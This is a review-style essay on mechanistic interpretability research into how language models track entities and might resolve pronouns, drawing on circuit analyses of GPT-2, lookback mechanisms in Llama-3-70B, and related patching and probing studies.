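In indirect object identification, a model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small does this. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time.

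The circuit starts at the second "John", where some heads attend to the first "John" and others to the word after it, "went". Both kinds add information about where the first "John" is. At the last position, "to", another group of heads puts 51% of its attention, on average, on the second "John". These heads copy that information and use it to steer a third group, the name movers, away from both mentions of John. The name movers put 59% of their attention on "Mary" and copy her name into the prediction.

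The heads at the second "John" mostly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' output with output from sentences that gave a different position for the first mention. This did at least 88% as much damage as replacing the output of the heads that steer the name movers. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position did less than 8% as much. They describe this as heads communicating by pointers.

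So GPT-2 retrieves "Mary" late, from the name's original position, but it connects the two mentions of John earlier, at the second one. The circuit relies mainly on John's position even though his name is available there, so a pronoun might plausibly carry the position of the name it refers to. But this task only requires the model to avoid John's name, and a position is enough for that. Predicting what John does next could require more information about him.

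The first step wouldn't work if the sentence had "he" in place of the second "John", because heads that attend to an earlier copy of the same word would have no copy to attend to. The model could still predict "Mary" by avoiding men's names, without linking "he" to John. A fair test would again need two people of the same gender and a clue before the pronoun.

When the researchers disabled all the name movers, the circuit's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

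### Later tests of the circuit

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added sentences such as "Mary was happy" before the sentence in which John gives away the drink, so that both names appear more than once. A model that ruled out every repeated name would have no name left to choose. The table gives the difference in log-probability between "Mary" and "John" for the whole model and for the original circuit alone.

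| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The full model performs worse when Mary's name recurs, while the circuit's performance barely drops. To test the circuit alone, researchers replace the signals on all other paths with averages. This also removes the signal that "Mary" is repeated, so the second "John" is the only repetition the circuit can detect. In the full model, one of the steering heads, head 6 of layer 8, divides its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

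When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on these sentences, they found all the same heads, with extra connections from the added words. The method is therefore more general than the simple rule suggests, but less tidy than it looks in the isolated circuit. A story with several pronouns would create the same difficulty, since each mention could pass on a pointer and the model would have to select one at the last position.

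Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied how Pythia models learned the task during training. After 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name only 31.7% of the time. It already had heads that copied the repeated name, but it learned to suppress that name later in training.

They replaced the vector at the second "John" in layers 3 to 5 with the vector from a sentence that has "Alice" in that position. After 2,000 training steps, this helped, raising the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" from −0.753 to 0.200. At the end of training, it lowered the preference from 3.790 to −0.333. Random vectors had almost the same effects, so the effects came from removing the original vector rather than from what replaced it.

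The trained model therefore depends on information at the second mention in those layers. But the second "John" is the only word that shows which name to avoid, so any method would have to get information from it. We can't tell from this result whether that information is a pointer or a name.

### The lookback mechanism

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found pointers in much larger models. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Bob believes the bottle contains.

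A lookback uses two copies of the same reference, such as "first character". The model stores one copy, the address, at an earlier word, along with the payload, which is the information it may need later. It puts the other copy, the pointer, at the position from which it will search. An attention head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. Because the two match, the head attends to the earlier word and copies the payload.

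For the question about Bob, the model uses two lookbacks in a row:

1. While reading the story, the model labels the characters, objects and drinks by order. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first object and beer is the first drink.
2. Attention heads copy the labels of Bob and the bottle to "beer". These labels are the address, and the payload beside them is the label "first drink".
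3. In the question, "Bob" and "bottle" get the same labels as in the story, and heads copy these to the last position as a pointer.
4. The pointer matches the address at "beer", so a head copies the label "first drink" to the last position.
5. That label then serves as a second pointer. It leads a head back to "beer", and this time the head copies the drink itself.

To test the last step, the researchers used a story whose answer was "coffee", the second drink. They replaced the vector at its last position with the one from another story, in which the characters and objects came in the opposite order and the drinks were different. The answer to that story was "tea", the first drink.

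After layer 56, the patch made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, so the vector held the drink itself. Between layers 34 and 52, the patch made it answer "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The vector must have held a pointer, something like "first drink", which picks out beer in the story being patched. The donor sentence "Anna, who admires Maria, had blamed herself" would reveal a pointer at "herself" in the same way, if there is one.

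To test the address, Prakash and colleagues replaced the drinks' vectors with ones from a version of the story that had its two sentences in the opposite order. Each drink kept its name but got the other one's labels. In layers 33 to 38, this made the model answer with the wrong drink. The labels were therefore already at the drinks, where they could guide the later search.

Another experiment shows how a patch can miss information that the model uses. Some stories state whether one character can see the other's actions. Patching the sentence that states this changed the answer only up to layer 23, while patching the question and answer words worked only after layer 31. Between those layers, only patching both places together changed the answer. The researchers infer that one place held an address and the other a pointer, and that changing only one broke the match. Patching "herself" alone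 could fail for the same reason, even if the model had stored a pointer there.

The evidence for lookbacks is strong for these stories, partly because the patches produced answers that would otherwise be surprising. But each experiment used 80 stories with only two characters, and the model could already answer the questions about them. Many smaller models couldn't do the task reliably, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right only 35% of the time without the extra sentences about who sees what. The questions also repeat the character's name, so the model can find Bob's label by looking for an earlier "Bob".

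### A pronoun that stores a pointer

Suppose a model used lookbacks to complete "Maria said that Anna had blamed herself. The one who got the blame was". It would label Maria as the first woman and Anna as the second. At "herself", a head would find the subject of the clause and copy only the label "second woman". At "was", another head would retrieve that label from "herself", and a head in a later layer would use it to find "Anna" and copy the name.

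This would fall between fully lazy and fully eager, because the model works out which woman is meant when it reads the pronoun but still has to go back to "Anna" for her identity.

A pointer takes up little room, because with two women in the text it only has to distinguish the first from the second. It also gives the model access to everything stored at "Anna", while a copied identity includes only what the head copied. But using a pointer takes an extra step. In Llama, the label for the drink was at the last position from layer 34, and the model didn't use it to retrieve the drink until after layer 52. A pointer alone wouldn't be enough in the example about the pilot and the surgeon, where the word right after "she" depends on Anna's job.

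Lookbacks also suggest a reason to resolve a pronoun early. In the story about Bob, "beer" gets its labels before any question appears. If a story about two women said "She is a surgeon", the model would need the right woman's label at "surgeon", and the obvious place to get it is "she". If it hadn't resolved "she" by then, it could only record that the surgeon is whoever "she" refers to, and would have to identify the woman later.

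The stories already contain a pronoun that could test this idea. Bob grabs a bottle and "fills it with beer", and the bottle's label ends up at "beer". The label could have come directly from "bottle" or through "it". Prakash and colleagues' main experiments patched the characters, objects and drinks, which doesn't separate these routes. To help separate them, researchers could replace the vector at "it" with one that carries the cup's label and check which label reaches "beer".

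### Boxes whose contents change

Some facts change as a text goes on, so keeping an up-to-date record could help a model. Tang and colleagues tested whether models do this, using texts about seven numbered boxes. Each text first lists what is in each box, then gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

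They trained probes on CodeLlama-13B's vector at the final "the". Probes that predicted whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90% of the time (chance is about 50%). Probes that predicted which box each object was in were right less than 30% of the time for objects in the text (chance is about 12%). So the vector contained information about the contents of the box in question, but hardly any about the other boxes.

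The box's earlier and final contents could be decoded at about the same depth in the model, which suggests that it didn't work through the changes one at a time in successive layers. If it had, the earlier contents should have been easiest to decode in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant instructions in parallel once it knows which box the question is about.

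This is evidence against a running summary of all seven boxes, but eager resolution requires much less than that. A model could resolve "she" when it reads the word without keeping a list of everyone in the story. Recording the new contents of the box just mentioned at each instruction would be a closer comparison, but Tang and colleagues couldn't decode those contents there either.

The model does record removals early. At "jar" in "Remove the jar from Box 2", it adds a tag that later makes "jar" a less likely answer. When the researchers erased the tag in an early layer, the model often listed the jar again. The tag doesn't record which box the object was removed from, which causes mistakes. If the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove it from Box 0, the hat should stay in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B wrongly omitted the hat from Box 3's contents 84% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B did so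 49% of the time.

Tang and colleagues suspect that the explicit object names in the instructions are why models don't update the boxes step by step. Because the instructions name the objects, we can learn only a limited amount about pronouns from the study. In "The jar is in Box 2. Remove it from Box 2", a tag at "it" would make "jar" a less likely answer only if the model also connected "it" to the jar, at that point or later.

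### Late layers that copy a name

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* also tested which of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers retrieve the name in prompts such as "Einstein is my friend. What is my friend's name?" The researchers let the last position read the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers, and replaced it with a meaningless token in the other layers.

Windows in the first half of the model never produced the right person. In the second half, two groups of layers contributed most to recovering the right person, one around layer 20 and the other near the end. The best 12-layer windows came close to full recovery. Blocking attention to the name in the same two groups also caused the most errors, so the pattern is probably not an artifact of the window method. The window experiments left out prompts where the model already failed once the other words couldn't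 attend to the name, so they cover the easier cases.

The researchers also did the reverse, blocking the last position from attending to the name in every layer but letting all the other words attend to it. Almost every answer was then a wrong name or no name, so the other words' positions generally didn't contain a copy of the name that the model could use.

For pronouns, the most interesting of those other words are "my friend" in the question, because the phrase refers to Einstein much as "he" would. If the model had stored his identity there, the last position could have retrieved it without attending to his name. This is more direct evidence against the eager account than the rest of the study, because even an answer like "Albert" would have counted as identifying him.

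It doesn't count against a pointer, though. A pointer at "my friend" would lead back to "Einstein", where the last position could no longer read anything. In the earlier experiment on this kind of prompt, blocking the other words from attending to the name made the last position attend to the name less, which would fit a pointer.

The prompts contain no third-person pronouns and only require the model to produce a name. Storing Einstein's identity at "my friend" may be of little use when the name is a few words away, just as the models that had to write out names from single vectors often didn't store rare ones in full. But the word after "he" often depends on who "he" refers to.

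### Three ways to find an entity

Labels like "first drink" work well when there are two drinks. *Mixing Mechanisms* tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 groups of entities and found that the models combine three methods to retrieve an entity.

One of its examples starts with "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. In a second text, the donor, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. Just before the model retrieved its answer, the researchers replaced the original's vector at the last position with the donor's, so that the new answer would show what the vector contained.

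| What the vector contains | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| A position, "second pair" | Jam |
| The name from the question, "Ann" | Ale |
| A direct pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |

The paper calls these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms, though the last has nothing to do with reflexive pronouns.

With 20 groups, Gemma-2-2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. In the middle of the list, position explained only about 20% of the answers, and many of the other answers came from nearby groups. The model relied more on the two other methods there, mostly using the name from the question when the answer came last in its group and a direct pointer when the answer came first.

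Causal masking explains the difference, because it lets attention heads copy information from earlier words to later ones but not back. In "Tim loves tea", a head can copy "Tim" to "tea", so the model can later find "tea" by searching for the word with "Tim" attached. A head can't copy "tea" back to "Tim", so to answer "Who loves tea?" the model first has to find a pointer to "Tim" at a later word and then follow it back.

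The researchers combined the three methods in one formula. The score for the entity in group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

where $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and direct-pointer methods select. The first term is a bell curve, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring groups, and its width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. The other two terms each raise a single group. The weights $w_{\text{lex}}$ and $w_{\text{ref}}$ also depend on which group that is.

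In Gemma-2-2B, the combined formula's predictions were about 95% similar to the model's probabilities after patching. A formula that used only an exact position reached 44%, less than the 50% from giving every group the same probability. So the combined formula describes the model's behaviour well, at least on lists like these.

Positions become even less reliable in long texts. When the researchers put filler sentences between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in total, the positional signal nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. If pronouns store positions, a model should tend to confuse characters who appear close together in the middle of a long story. But a story that mentions the same people many times lacks the regular order of a list of people and drinks, so it is unclear what "the seventh person" would mean there.

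A direct pointer is also harder than a position to distinguish from a stored identity. Suppose "herself" in "Maria said that Anna had blamed herself" contains a pointer to the word "Anna". Patching that pointer into the same sentence with the names swapped would change the answer to "Anna", as a stored identity would.

The two should differ in a text that doesn't mention Anna, because a direct pointer fails if the word it points to is missing. The researchers used this difference in a separate set of texts to distinguish pointers from answers the model had already retrieved. For a pronoun, one could patch the vector for "herself" into "Maria said that Julia had blamed herself" and see whether "Anna" becomes a more likely answer. If it did, the vector would have to contain information about Anna, because the text would have no "Anna" to point to.
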